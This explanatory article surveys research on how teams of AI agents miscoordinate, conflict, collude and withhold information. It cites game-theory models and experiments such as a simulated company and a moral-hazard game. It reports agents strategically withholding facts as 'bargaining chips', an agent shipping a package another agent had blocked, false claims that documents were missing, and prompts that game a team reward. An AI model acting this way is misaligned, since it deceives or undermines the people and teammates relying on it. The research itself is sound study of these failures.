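# Competition, collusion and withheld information among AI agents that work together, and the effect of their role definitions

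## What a team of AI agents is and how it can fail

A multi-agent system is a set of AI programs, called agents, that divide a job among themselves and exchange messages as they work. Each agent runs on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Organisations use these agents to write software, answer customers and process documents. Usually one organisation runs every agent in the system, but agents that act for different people or firms have begun to interact in shared workspaces and markets.

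Dividing work among agents lets them specialise and run in parallel. It also creates failures that can't be found by testing one agent at a time. An agent may have a fact that another needs but never send it. Two agents may undo each other's work because their instructions clash. The pricing agents of rival shops may settle on a high price together. Sometimes every agent notices a problem but leaves it to the others. Researchers study these failures by looking at the models, the channels between them, and the text that defines each agent's job.

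### Agents, contexts and role definitions

The Australian government-funded study *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent by a loop in which a model plans a step, calls a tool (such as a web search or a command that edits a file), observes the result and plans again. Software around the model, called the harness, runs this loop by turning the model's text into actions and the results back into text. By this definition, a chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent.

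An agent can use only what its model learned in training and the text it currently has, which is called its context. The context begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. It grows to include the task, tool results, the agent's own earlier output and messages from others. In a team, the system prompt includes the role definition, which states the agent's goal, scope, authority and relationship to the other agents.

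Suppose a firm sets up a small team of AI agents to release a software update. A manager agent directs three workers: a coder, a tester and a writer that prepares the user guide. All four can open a shared folder and message each other by name.

| Agent | What it can see | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | The firm's request and deadline, its own role definition, the replies that workers send it | The workers' tool results and reasoning |
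| Coder | Its assignment, the code files it has opened | Test results that nobody has sent it, the deadline if the manager leaves it out |
| Tester | Its assignment, the full output of every test it has run | The firm's original request, messages between the manager and the coder |
| Writer | Its assignment, the files it has opened | Late changes to the code, unless somebody mentions them |

Now the tester runs forty checks, and one fails, only on older phones. The tester writes to the manager that testing is complete and the log is in the folder. The failure is recorded in the tester's context and in the log. The coder could open the log, but nothing prompts it to. The manager has one reassuring message and no sign that anything is missing from it. A shared folder makes a fact available, but the fact enters another agent's context only when that agent opens the file or someone sends it the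 contents.

A role definition can set five things that affect how an agent behaves. The first is the agent's goal. Two testers running on the same model may write different reports if one's goal is to find defects and the other's is to get the release out by Friday.

An agent's scope is the set of tasks it is responsible for, so it is not responsible for any task the scope leaves out. If the tester's role covers only whether features work, no agent is responsible for finding security holes unless another role includes that task. Limits on scope can also get lost when one agent hands part of its job to another. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents with separate files and separate employers had to work together. During handoffs, instructions such as a price ceiling or a required approval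 sometimes became narrower or broader, or disappeared.

An agent's authority is what it may decide, approve or stop. In one of the release tasks that Shekkizhar and colleagues ran, an agent in charge of security marked a malicious package as blocked, but the agent in charge of the release shipped it anyway. It could do so because the block was only a message, which nothing in the system enforced.

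A role can also fix an agent's access to information, including which files, tools and passwords it has. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which workers depend on a supervisor to give them login details. The last of the five is the agent's relation to the others: whose instructions it follows, whom it reports to, and whether the role text describes the other agents as colleagues or rivals.

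An operator can enforce some parts of a role definition with software. For example, a tester told to stay out of the finance folder can still open it unless the operator also withholds the password. Such permissions work well for access and fairly well for authority. They can't be used to give an agent a goal or inform it that another agent is a competitor, so those two parts depend mostly on the wording of the role.

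### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by whether the agents have the same goals and whether the people responsible for the system want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to act well together. Two runners who both want the gold medal don't have the same goal in this sense, since only one of them can win. In a driving simulation, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another on an Indian convention of pulling to the left. Either convention would have worked if both copies had followed it, but together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training.

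Agents with different goals are in conflict when they fail to cooperate although all could gain. This definition is broader than the everyday one and covers any outcome that misses an alternative in which at least one agent does better and none does worse. Conflict doesn't require hostility. For example, an AI assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town, so that its user can choose later, helps its user at the expense of other assistants' users. In contract negotiations between buyer and seller agents, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that 73 of 175 valid agreements missed gains of this sort, even though both sides had submitted matching contracts and might well have considered the deal a success.

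Collusion is cooperation that the people responsible do not want. The standard example is a market, where customers benefit because sellers compete. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite research finding that adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two sellers competed. Those algorithms were much simpler than language models, and they did not need instructions to raise prices together.

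Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as models get better at communicating and at predicting each other. They do not expect the same of conflict and collusion. Those problems come from the agents' goals, which more capable agents may achieve more fully.

Withholding means that an agent does not pass on information another agent needs or has asked for. It can occur in any of the three classes of failure rather than forming a fourth. Hammond and colleagues treat unequal information as a risk factor, a condition that can lead to failure whatever the agents' goals are. The tester that leaves out the failed check causes miscoordination, since all four agents want a release that works. Withholding between a buyer and a seller is a form of conflict, and it can hurt the side that withholds. In the classic used-car example, the owner of a good car cannot prove that it is good,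 so the buyer discounts whatever the owner says, and a sale that would have suited both falls through. Colluding agents may share information freely with each other but withhold it from their overseers. Sabotage between agents with clashing instructions is also a form of conflict, while a safety check that is skipped because every agent leaves it to the others is usually miscoordination.

The words "withhold", "compete" and "collude" describe what an agent does and what follows from it, and leave open whether the agent intended it. Reid and colleagues note the same about their own use of such terms. Hammond and colleagues point out that it is hard to speak of simple pricing algorithms intending to collude at all. It is more tempting to attribute intent to language models, because they produce fluent reasons for what they do.

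It can be hard to tell whether an agent has lied or made an oversight. In a case from Shekkizhar and colleagues, an agent working on an antitrust matter stated in its final document that an expert report and a data file had not been provided. Two other agents held them, and the first agent had never contacted either one. The statement would read the same whether the agent had overlooked its colleagues or lied. Logs can show that it never asked, but not why. Withholding information is also sometimes right. A negotiator should keep its client's highest price to itself, for example, but a compliance agent should not keep back evidence of a breach.

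### Payoffs, equilibrium and repetition

Two terms from game theory help explain conflict and collusion. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for one agent, given what every agent chose. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applies the term Nash equilibrium to language-model agents, defining it as a set of choices in which no agent can improve its own payoff by changing its choice alone.

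For example, two agents might serve different users and share a database that slows down under heavy use. Each agent can send few or many queries. In the table, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B sends few | B sends many |
|---|---|---|
| A sends few | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A sends many | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B sends few, A gets 5 by sending many and 3 by sending few. If B sends many, A gets 1 by sending many and 0 by sending few. Sending many is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to send many and get 1 each, although both would prefer the outcome where they send few and get 3 each. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent's own interest leads all of them to a worse result.

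Repetition can change the answer. Suppose the agents meet repeatedly, with no known last round, and each holds back until the other grabs, then grabs in every later round. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one. Holding back for ever yields 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. Grabbing yields 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good whenever *d* is one half or more, so agents that care enough about later rounds can keep holding back without an outside authority.

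Two sellers can keep prices high by the same reasoning, since whoever undercuts the other today faces a price war tomorrow. Repetition thus helps unwanted cooperation as well as the kind people want. It can also cause problems when agents share a resource. Hammond and colleagues note that once one agent takes more than its share, others often respond by taking more themselves, and the resource runs down faster.

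An agent's payoffs represent its goals. Hao and colleagues define the payoff of an agent with mixed motives as *a* × (its own gain) + (1 − *a*) × (the team's gain), where *a* runs from 0 for a pure team player to 1 for a purely selfish agent. In the database example, if the team's gain is the sum of the two agents' gains and the partner holds back, then holding back is worth 3*a* + 6(1 − *a*), or 6 − 3*a*, while grabbing is worth 5 whatever *a* is. Mutual restraint is therefore an equilibrium, even in a single round, when *a* is at most one third.

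One can think of the goal stated in a role definition as an attempt to set *a*. The attempt may fail, because a language model contains no such table and may not maximise anything consistently. Experiments are needed to find out whether its behaviour follows the calculation.

### How often such failures occur in ordinary work

Most experiments on conflict and collusion use situations that researchers built to provoke them. The usual reference for the base rate in ordinary tasks is Cemri and colleagues, who collected traces, complete records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven openly available systems. They chose tasks the systems were meant to handle, mostly from standard tests in programming, mathematics and everyday digital errands. Six of the systems still had failure rates from 41 to almost 87 per cent, on tests of differing difficulty.

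Annotators first read more than 150 traces without fixed categories, noted what went wrong and grouped the notes. Three of them then independently labelled the same small samples. Their agreement in the first round was low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. They rewrote the definitions and tried again until kappa reached 0.88. The final list has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the specification and design of the system, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of the result. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then applied the labels and agreed with the human experts at a kappa of 0.77, which made it possible to label far more traces than people could read.

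The October 2025 version covers 1,642 traces. The six kinds of failure between agents make up about 32 per cent of all failures. Withholding information accounts for 0.85 per cent and disobeying a role specification for 1.5 per cent. In an earlier version from April 2025, which covered a little over 200 traces, failures between agents made up 37 per cent.

These percentages are shares of the failures found, and don't directly measure the share of runs in which an agent withheld something. The low figure for withholding also depends on how failures were categorized, since failing to ask for clarification and ignoring another agent's input are separate categories. Withholding occurred mostly in runs that failed. In one trace from a system that repairs software, an agent whose job was to search the code found a fix and didn't share it.

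The figure for roles shows only that agents seldom stepped outside the role they had. An agent can still do harm by following its role faithfully if the role is too narrow or sets it against another agent, and a count of disobedience does not include that harm. Cemri and colleagues put much of the blame on the design of the systems. They also tried rewriting role specifications, with limited gains.

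The models that produced the traces are also much less capable than those in use at the end of 2026. They are GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all released between 2023 and early 2025.

The measured rate of withholding depends on the task and the way of counting. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same 14 labels to agents running on three small open models, in tasks that included some where each agent held facts the others lacked. A judge model marked withholding in 18.5 per cent of conversations before training meant to improve how the agents used information, and in 18.7 per cent afterwards. These rates are about twenty times the one Cemri and colleagues reported, but they are not directly comparable with it, because the earlier rate is a share of failures rather than of conversations and the newer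 tasks gave agents more to withhold.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 debates in which agents using open-weight models reached a wrong answer. Faulty reasoning was equally common in these debates and in a sample of successful ones (35 per cent of each), but coordination failures appeared in 53 per cent of the failed debates and 14 per cent of the successful ones. The two groups differed most in how often wrong assumptions persisted after correction, partly because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct itself.

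Giving the debaters explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often they failed, which is a reason not to expect much from job titles. But the debaters were all trying to answer one question correctly, so we can infer little from this result about roles that give agents different goals or powers.

There are no comparable rates for recent models. Shekkizhar and colleagues recorded runs of 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in 488 scenarios ranging from legal work to auctions. They report which failures occurred but not how often, because each model ran mainly in its own maker's harness, which makes the effects of model and harness hard to separate. The kinds of failure are familiar. Lead agents submitted the final work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Agents said documents were missing when another agent had them. No agent in any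 of the traces went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim.

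## Withholding information when sharing is free

Counts of failures in ordinary work show that agents sometimes withhold information, but they rarely show why. An agent may have had something to lose by sharing it, or a reason to keep it secret. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a simulated company where agents lose nothing by sharing information, none of it is confidential, and agents are told to cooperate. Five of the eight models they tested still finished less than half of the possible work.

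### The simulated company

Ten agents, all running on the same model, work for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as one department's budget or one region's market data, and each agent starts with its own set of about ten. Each agent also has two open tasks, which each need four pieces drawn at random from the 100. For each task, an agent usually has to get three or four of the pieces from other agents.

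The agents take turns in random order. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, with no limit on the number of actions. A public directory lists who holds each piece, and a sender keeps a copy of whatever it sends. Each finished task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it, and a new task takes its place. An agent can also send a false value, which halves the recipient's revenue from a task that uses it.

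The instructions give every agent the goal of "maximizing the system's overall revenue". But the game also keeps a separate account for each agent, so there are two quantities that an agent might try to increase. If *r* is the revenue per task and *n*ᵢ is the number of tasks that agent *i* submits, they are:

- the agent's own revenue, *R*ᵢ = *r* × *n*ᵢ
- the group's revenue, *W* = *R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*₁₀

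Suppose agent 3 sends agent 1 the last piece of information it needs for a task. Agent 1 can now earn $10,000, so *W* can rise by that amount, while *R*₃ stays the same. The instruction favours sharing, but agent 3's own payoff gives it no reason to share or to refuse. Yadav and colleagues call this the instruction–utility gap.

This is a much easier test than the shared database described earlier, where an agent had to give up a gain to help the other. In Hao and colleagues' formula, where *a* is the weight on an agent's own gain, sending that last piece is worth *a* × 0 + (1 − *a*) × $10,000, which is positive for every *a* below 1. Even an agent that is 99 per cent selfish should therefore send the piece, and a completely selfish one should be indifferent.

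The formula covers only the direct effect of one message. Over 20 rounds, a selfish agent might gain by withholding a piece until another agent offers something for it, if the others give in to that pressure. Such bargaining goes against the instructions, because each round of delay reduces the group's revenue.

Each task takes two rounds, because an agent requests its missing pieces in one round and submits the task in the next, after the holders reply. Ten agents with two tasks each at a time can therefore finish about 10 × 2 × (20 ÷ 2) = 200 tasks in 20 rounds. Yadav and colleagues wrote a simple program that requests everything it needs, answers every request truthfully and submits at once. It averaged 204 tasks, which they use as the ceiling. The average is slightly above 200 because copies of the pieces spread during the game, so agents already hold more of what their new tasks need.

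### How eight models performed

Each model played five times. A model's score could be low because its agents didn't send information, or because they didn't ask for it or submit their finished tasks. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece of information in every round, and the agents decided whether to send it. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit.

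| Model | Tasks finished, normal play | Share of ceiling, normal play | Share of ceiling, requests automated | Share of ceiling, sending automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 103 | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 46% | 70% | 75% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 30% | 86% | 26% |
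| o3 | 34 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 6% | 30% | 14% |

The paper's title comes from a comparison of two OpenAI models, in which o3, the more capable one, finished a third as many tasks as o3-mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's flagship at the time, came first among the eight models tested. Across all eight, the correlation between performance in the game and ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results therefore show that a capable model can do badly at this task, but not that capability makes no difference, much less that it makes cooperation worse.

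In the automated versions, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all passed 90 per cent of the ceiling when software did the sending, so they could ask for pieces and submit tasks. All three stayed below 20 per cent when software did the asking instead. Yadav and colleagues attribute these models' failures to a lack of cooperation rather than a lack of competence. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well enough but was poor at asking for pieces and submitting tasks.

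### Unwilling, or unable to keep up?

The conclusion fits o3 better than it fits o3-mini. In normal play, o3-mini answered 95 per cent of requests and reached half the ceiling. Automating the requests cut its output from 103 tasks to about 35, when it should have helped or at worst made no difference. The agents answered only 77 per cent of requests, and the share of ready tasks they submitted fell from 95 to 61 per cent.

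Unwillingness to share can't easily explain that last figure, because an agent that has all four pieces and doesn't submit the task loses revenue for itself as well as for the group. Overload is a plausible alternative, since a model that copes with a few messages per turn may lose track of its own work when there are many. At the start, the ten agents together lack about 72 pieces, so the software sends each agent about seven requests in the first round and repeats the unanswered ones every round after that. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks with twenty agents than with ten, although the maximum had doubled to 400.

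The figures for answered requests should also be read with caution. An appendix gives o3-mini's rate in normal play as 70.5 per cent, for the same average number of tasks. If that figure is correct, automation didn't lower the rate, though the fall in submissions still needs explaining. A low rate also doesn't necessarily mean that agents are withholding, because an agent that asks three holders for the same piece needs only one reply. In one version of the game, DeepSeek-R1 answered only 57 per cent of requests but still reached 82 per cent of the ceiling.

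GPT-5-mini answered essentially every request in ten-round games, but only about half in 20-round games. A consistent unwillingness to share should also appear in short games. The model may instead have handled long message histories badly, or its agents may have started to bargain and then kept copying each other.

The agents had to write a private note explaining their strategy in each turn, and these notes contain direct evidence of bargaining. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of them for phrases about withholding, leverage and putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39 per cent of o3's notes, 8 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, and none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Another planned to "Await replies before sending any information so I can retain what I need."

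Yadav and colleagues read the notes as evidence of deliberate choice, though they allow that a model's written reasons may be rationalisations. In the second quotation, the agent withholds a piece in order to keep it, which makes no sense because a sender keeps its own copy. Another possibility is that the agent misunderstood the rules, or repeated the language of negotiation without working out whether it applied.

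The setting partly encouraged that language. Yadav and colleagues describe the environment as free of financial framing, but every agent's context included a revenue board listing the dollar earnings of all ten. The context also included the agent's past messages and notes, so once an agent had asked what it would get in return, the question stayed there for the rest of the game. A sample context from round 12 already contains several trades. All ten agents also ran on the same model.

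The notes don't support the claim that o3-mini has the same problem as o3. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained such phrases, and these seem to come from games in which it did badly, since those games averaged 27 tasks and its normal ones 103. So the evidence for strategic withholding is good for o3, moderate for GPT-5-mini and weak for o3-mini.

Even for o3, withholding explains only part of the shortfall. The agents submitted 45 per cent of the tasks they had all the pieces for, which implies that about 77 tasks became ready and more than 40 of them were never submitted.

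### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three small changes. The first added an explicit procedure to the instructions, telling agents to request everything they needed, send information to agents that asked for it, and submit each task as soon as they could. The second promised the sender a bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information, a tenth of the revenue from a task. The third hid the revenue board so agents could not compare their earnings. The table gives the average number of tasks finished, out of a possible 204, and the change from normal play.

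| Model | Normal play | Procedure | Sharing bonus | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 (+2%) | 163 (+1%) | 162 (+0.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 (+6%) | 126 (−5%) | 112 (−15%) |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 (+25%) | 123 (+20%) | 133 (+29%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 (+78%) | 137 (+47%) | 118 (+26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 (+99%) | 137 (+74%) | 117 (+49%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 (+21%) | 68 (+10%) | 64 (+4%) |
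| o3 | 34 | 63 (+83%) | 100 (+191%) | 42 (+22%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 (+64%) | 14 (+20%) | 25 (+114%) |

The percentage gains make the weakest performers look better than they were. o3's gain of 191 per cent brought it to only about half the ceiling, roughly the level o3-mini reached with no help. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output when the scores were hidden, but still completed only an eighth of the work.

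Yadav and colleagues argue that the procedure helps models that lack competence and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to cooperate. o3 fits this pattern, since the bonus helped it most. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit it, because the automated versions classed it as unwilling, yet it gained more tasks from the procedure (78) than from the bonus (59). The procedure can't separate the two causes, because one of its three lines is an order to share, which could help an unwilling model too.

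The bonus also helped o3 in ways other than making it share more. With the bonus, o3 answered 69 per cent of requests, up from 60, and submitted 77 per cent of its ready tasks, up from 45, although the bonus paid nothing for submitting. Agents that stop negotiating may have more attention left for their own tasks.

The agents can't spend the $1,000 bonus for sharing, and the experiment didn't retrain them. Reading about the bonus changed what they did, so in that respect it worked as another instruction. As a side effect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already sent some information that nobody had requested, sent more of it. The game cancelled duplicate transfers so that agents couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly for the same piece. An operator who rewarded messages in a real system would need a similar check.

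Hiding the scores gave the most uneven results. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 132 tasks to 112, though its games varied so much that the difference may be due to chance. This remedy also removed public system messages and the agents' own earlier notes, so o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini may have improved because their context was shorter or because they forgot previous bargaining, rather than because they could no longer compare scores.

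Other evidence suggests that the value of seeing what peers do depends on the task. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) covers 1,080 runs in which ten identical agents played six kinds of game, with varying access to one another's past actions. More access helped or did no harm where individual behaviour broadly matched the collective goal, but it made the outcome worse where agents could benefit from others' efforts without contributing. In one such game, the group did best when agents had no information about one another.

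The procedure was the only one of the three remedies that didn't lower any model's average. It also takes the least effort, since it adds only three lines to a role definition. The instruction to "cooperate" doesn't specify what cooperation requires, and some models evidently interpreted it as trading. "Send information to agents who requested it" is much harder to interpret that way.

Another option is to train agents by rewarding them for contributing facts that teammates can check, as *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* describes. After training, the agents brought more relevant evidence to the start of a discussion, and their scores on general tests of mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following changed by less than one percentage point. However, agents can volunteer more facts overall and still leave out an important one, and a judge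 model marked withholding at nearly the same rate as before.

### Does the problem persist in stronger models?

All eight models in the company experiment date from 2025. Later results on related tasks are more favourable to capable models. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It gave each of two copies of a model half of a puzzle and compared their joint score with that of one copy that saw the whole puzzle. The loss from working as a pair shrank steadily with capability. The weakest models lost about half of their solo success, and even the strongest lost some.

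The copies often failed because neither asked the other a specific question. They also made up facts that neither half contained, or accepted an answer without checking it. Instructions aimed at these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss. The procedure in the simulated company had a similar effect, but Sun and colleagues studied pairs that gave one joint answer, so the copies had no separate scores and nothing to bargain over.

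van Erven's *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size in a simulation where agents draw on a common resource. o3's result therefore seems unlikely to reflect a general tendency of stronger or more deliberate models. It may come from o3's own training, or from how that training interacts with a game that displays everyone's earnings. Testing newer models in the same game would help to settle this.

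### When information costs something to obtain

Agents in the simulated company already hold the facts their teammates need, but in other settings an agent often has to find the fact first. If the tester in a software team spends an hour checking a file that matters only to the coder, it has less time for its own work. Economists call this problem moral hazard. If effort is burdensome and hard for others to observe, and the person who makes it receives only part of the benefit, that person will make too little effort.

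The economist Bengt Holmström worked out the theory for human teams in 1982. Suppose an agent's effort costs it *c*, adds *Y* to the team's result, and earns the agent a share *s* of that addition. The effort is worthwhile for the team whenever *Y* is greater than *c*, but for the agent only when *s* × *Y* is greater than *c*. A self-interested agent will therefore not do work that is useful to the team when *c* is between *s* × *Y* and *Y*.

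*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turned this into a game for two agents. Each agent must choose among several options with visible values. One option is unsafe, and only the agent's partner can find out which. First, each agent either answers a question of its own, which earns 0.35, or loses 0.10 to learn which of its partner's options is unsafe. An agent that has learned this can then post an anonymous warning. Finally, both agents choose. A correct choice earns 0.15, and each agent gets another 0.50 if both choices are correct.

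The table below shows the payoffs if agents pass on what they learn, use the warnings they get, and choose wrongly without a warning. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff.

| | B pays to help A | B answers its own question |
|---|---|---|
| A pays to help B | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| A answers its own question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

There are two equilibria, one where both agents help and one where neither does, because in each case an agent gains nothing by switching alone. Both do better when they help each other, but helping is risky. If A expects B to help with probability *p*, helping brings A an extra 0.50 × *p* from team success and costs it 0.45 (the 0.10 fee plus the 0.35 it could have earned). So A should help only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that B will too.

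Malenfant separately recorded how often agents paid for the information, how often they passed it on, and how often the team succeeded. The results below are percentages.

| Model | Paid for the information | Passed it on | Team succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 90 | 89 | 78 |
| OLMo3.1-32B | 59 | 53 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 51 | 51 | 22 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 44 | 44 | 20 |
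| Claude Fable 5 | 27 | 2 | 0 |
| OLMo-7B | 77 | 11 | 1 |

Team success drops faster than the other rates partly because both agents have to receive and use a warning. The separate measures show that models with similar scores failed in different ways. OLMo-7B, a small open model, usually paid for the information but then failed to communicate it, while Fable 5 mostly worked on its own question. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 also broke the required answer format in more than half of their episodes, so their low scores don't measure willingness alone.

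Sol paid less often as the fee rose, in 99 per cent of cases at a fee of 0.15, 70 per cent at 0.30 and 4 per cent at 0.40. A self-interested agent would stop paying once the fee passed 0.15, even if its partner was certain to help. The two agents together gain from helping until the fee reaches 0.30. In this version, Sol's behaviour was closer to maximising the pair's combined gain than its own.

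A further experiment removed the uncertainty about the partner by scripting its actions, so the team succeeded if and only if the agent paid. Malenfant then varied the agent's share of the team reward. In this setup, paying raises the agent's own payoff when its share is greater than 0.35 plus the fee. At a fee of 0.10, for example, the agent breaks even at a share of 0.45.

Sol followed this rule almost exactly. It never paid when its share was just below the break-even point and always paid when it was just above. Opus 4.8 paid in 46 per cent of the decisions where paying lowered its own payoff, and Fable 5 paid in 98 per cent. All three answered questions about the payoffs correctly. In some of their explanations, Opus and Fable acknowledged the loss but prioritised protecting the other agent from an unsafe choice.

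The ranking is nearly the reverse of the one in the full game. Sol was the best teammate when helping could raise its own payoff, and stopped helping when its assigned payoff was higher if it didn't help. Fable gave up some of its own payoff to help when success was certain, but seldom did so when success also depended on the partner. Neither "cooperative" nor "selfish" describes either model well. If an operator defines an agent's role around its own score, Sol in particular is likely to skip work that helps others but lowers that score.

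Training a model on group results may not be enough to prevent this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports on a model trained with collective rewards and then tested in a public-goods game, in which each player decides how much of its money to put into a common fund. As training went on, contributions rose to 81 per cent of what players had, fell to 31 per cent, and ended at about half. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed between 94 and 97 per cent.

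Rewarding team success can also produce success without any sharing. Malenfant used an automatic method to rewrite Muse Spark's instructions until the team scored well. Success rose from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of cases in which agents paid for information fell from 51 per cent to almost zero. The rewritten instructions relied on a pattern in the game. The option with the highest visible value was always the unsafe one, so agents could avoid it without asking anybody. Success fell to 12.5 per cent when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

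He then built a second method that compares episodes with identical visible text but different unsafe options. It gives credit for paying for information only if the information improves the result in every version. With the instructions this method produced, Muse Spark and Opus 4.8 paid for the information, passed it on and succeeded every time, whichever option was unsafe. OLMo-7B paid in 99 per cent of cases but passed on the information in only 65 per cent, and its team succeeded in 42 per cent.

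## Failing to combine what each agent knows

In the simulated company, a public directory listed who held each piece of information, and each task specified the pieces it required. Most work comes with neither, so an agent willing to share everything it knows may still leave out the decisive fact because it doesn't know that the fact is decisive or that no other agent has it.

### The hidden profile

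Suppose the four agents in the release team have to decide whether to ship the update on Friday or wait a week. They all know three facts that favour Friday: the main features work, the customer asked for that date, and a rival product comes out soon after. Each agent also knows one fact that favours waiting, which the other three don't know. For simplicity, every fact carries the same weight.

| Agent | Facts for Friday | Facts for waiting | Balance |
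|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | The three shared facts | Support staff are away that weekend | 3 to 1 for Friday |
| Coder | The three shared facts | A supplier will fix a faulty component on Monday | 3 to 1 for Friday |
| Tester | The three shared facts | One check fails on older phones | 3 to 1 for Friday |
| Writer | The three shared facts | The user guide describes the old menus | 3 to 1 for Friday |
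| All four together | The three shared facts | All four private facts | 4 to 3 for waiting |

All four agents would vote for Friday at first, and their agreement would seem to confirm the choice. If one agent then withheld its private fact, the other three would see a tie. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, a group decision in which the facts everyone shares favour the wrong option and the facts that only one member has favour the right one.

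Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight good points to four for each rival. In one version, each student read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, and read four good points and one bad one about candidate B. Together, the four students had enough information to see that A was better, but groups tended to choose whoever had the most support before the discussion. When every member had the full profiles, groups chose A 83 per cent of the time, according to a textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong.

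Stasser and Titus attributed the result to which facts come up in discussion. People rarely say everything they know, and a fact that four people know has four chances to come up. If each member mentions any given fact it knows with probability *p*, a private fact comes up with probability *p*, and a fact that all four share comes up with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴. If *p* is 0.3, these are 0.30 and 0.76, so the release team would on average hear 2.3 facts for Friday and 1.2 for waiting. Each member would have to mention about three quarters of what it knows for the team to hear as many facts for waiting as for Friday. People also tend to bring up facts that support the option they already prefer, which in a hidden profile is the wrong one.

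Later experiments confirmed the pattern. In a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which *Consilience* (2026) summarises, groups discussed common information much more than unique information, and they found the right answer less often than groups whose members each had all the facts.

A group can fail a hidden-profile task at any of four steps. A member must notice that its fact matters, say it, and be believed, and then the others must change their votes. In human groups, much depends on whether members say what they know. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors had received a nomination for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much unshared information they discussed. But members may stay silent because they never noticed that their facts mattered, so counting what people say doesn't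 show which of the first two steps failed.

### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) turned the design into HiddenBench, a set of 65 decision tasks for groups of language-model agents. They wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from studies with people, and selected the other 57 from 200 drafted by GPT-4.1. They kept the drafts that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved when given all the facts and usually got wrong when given only some of them.

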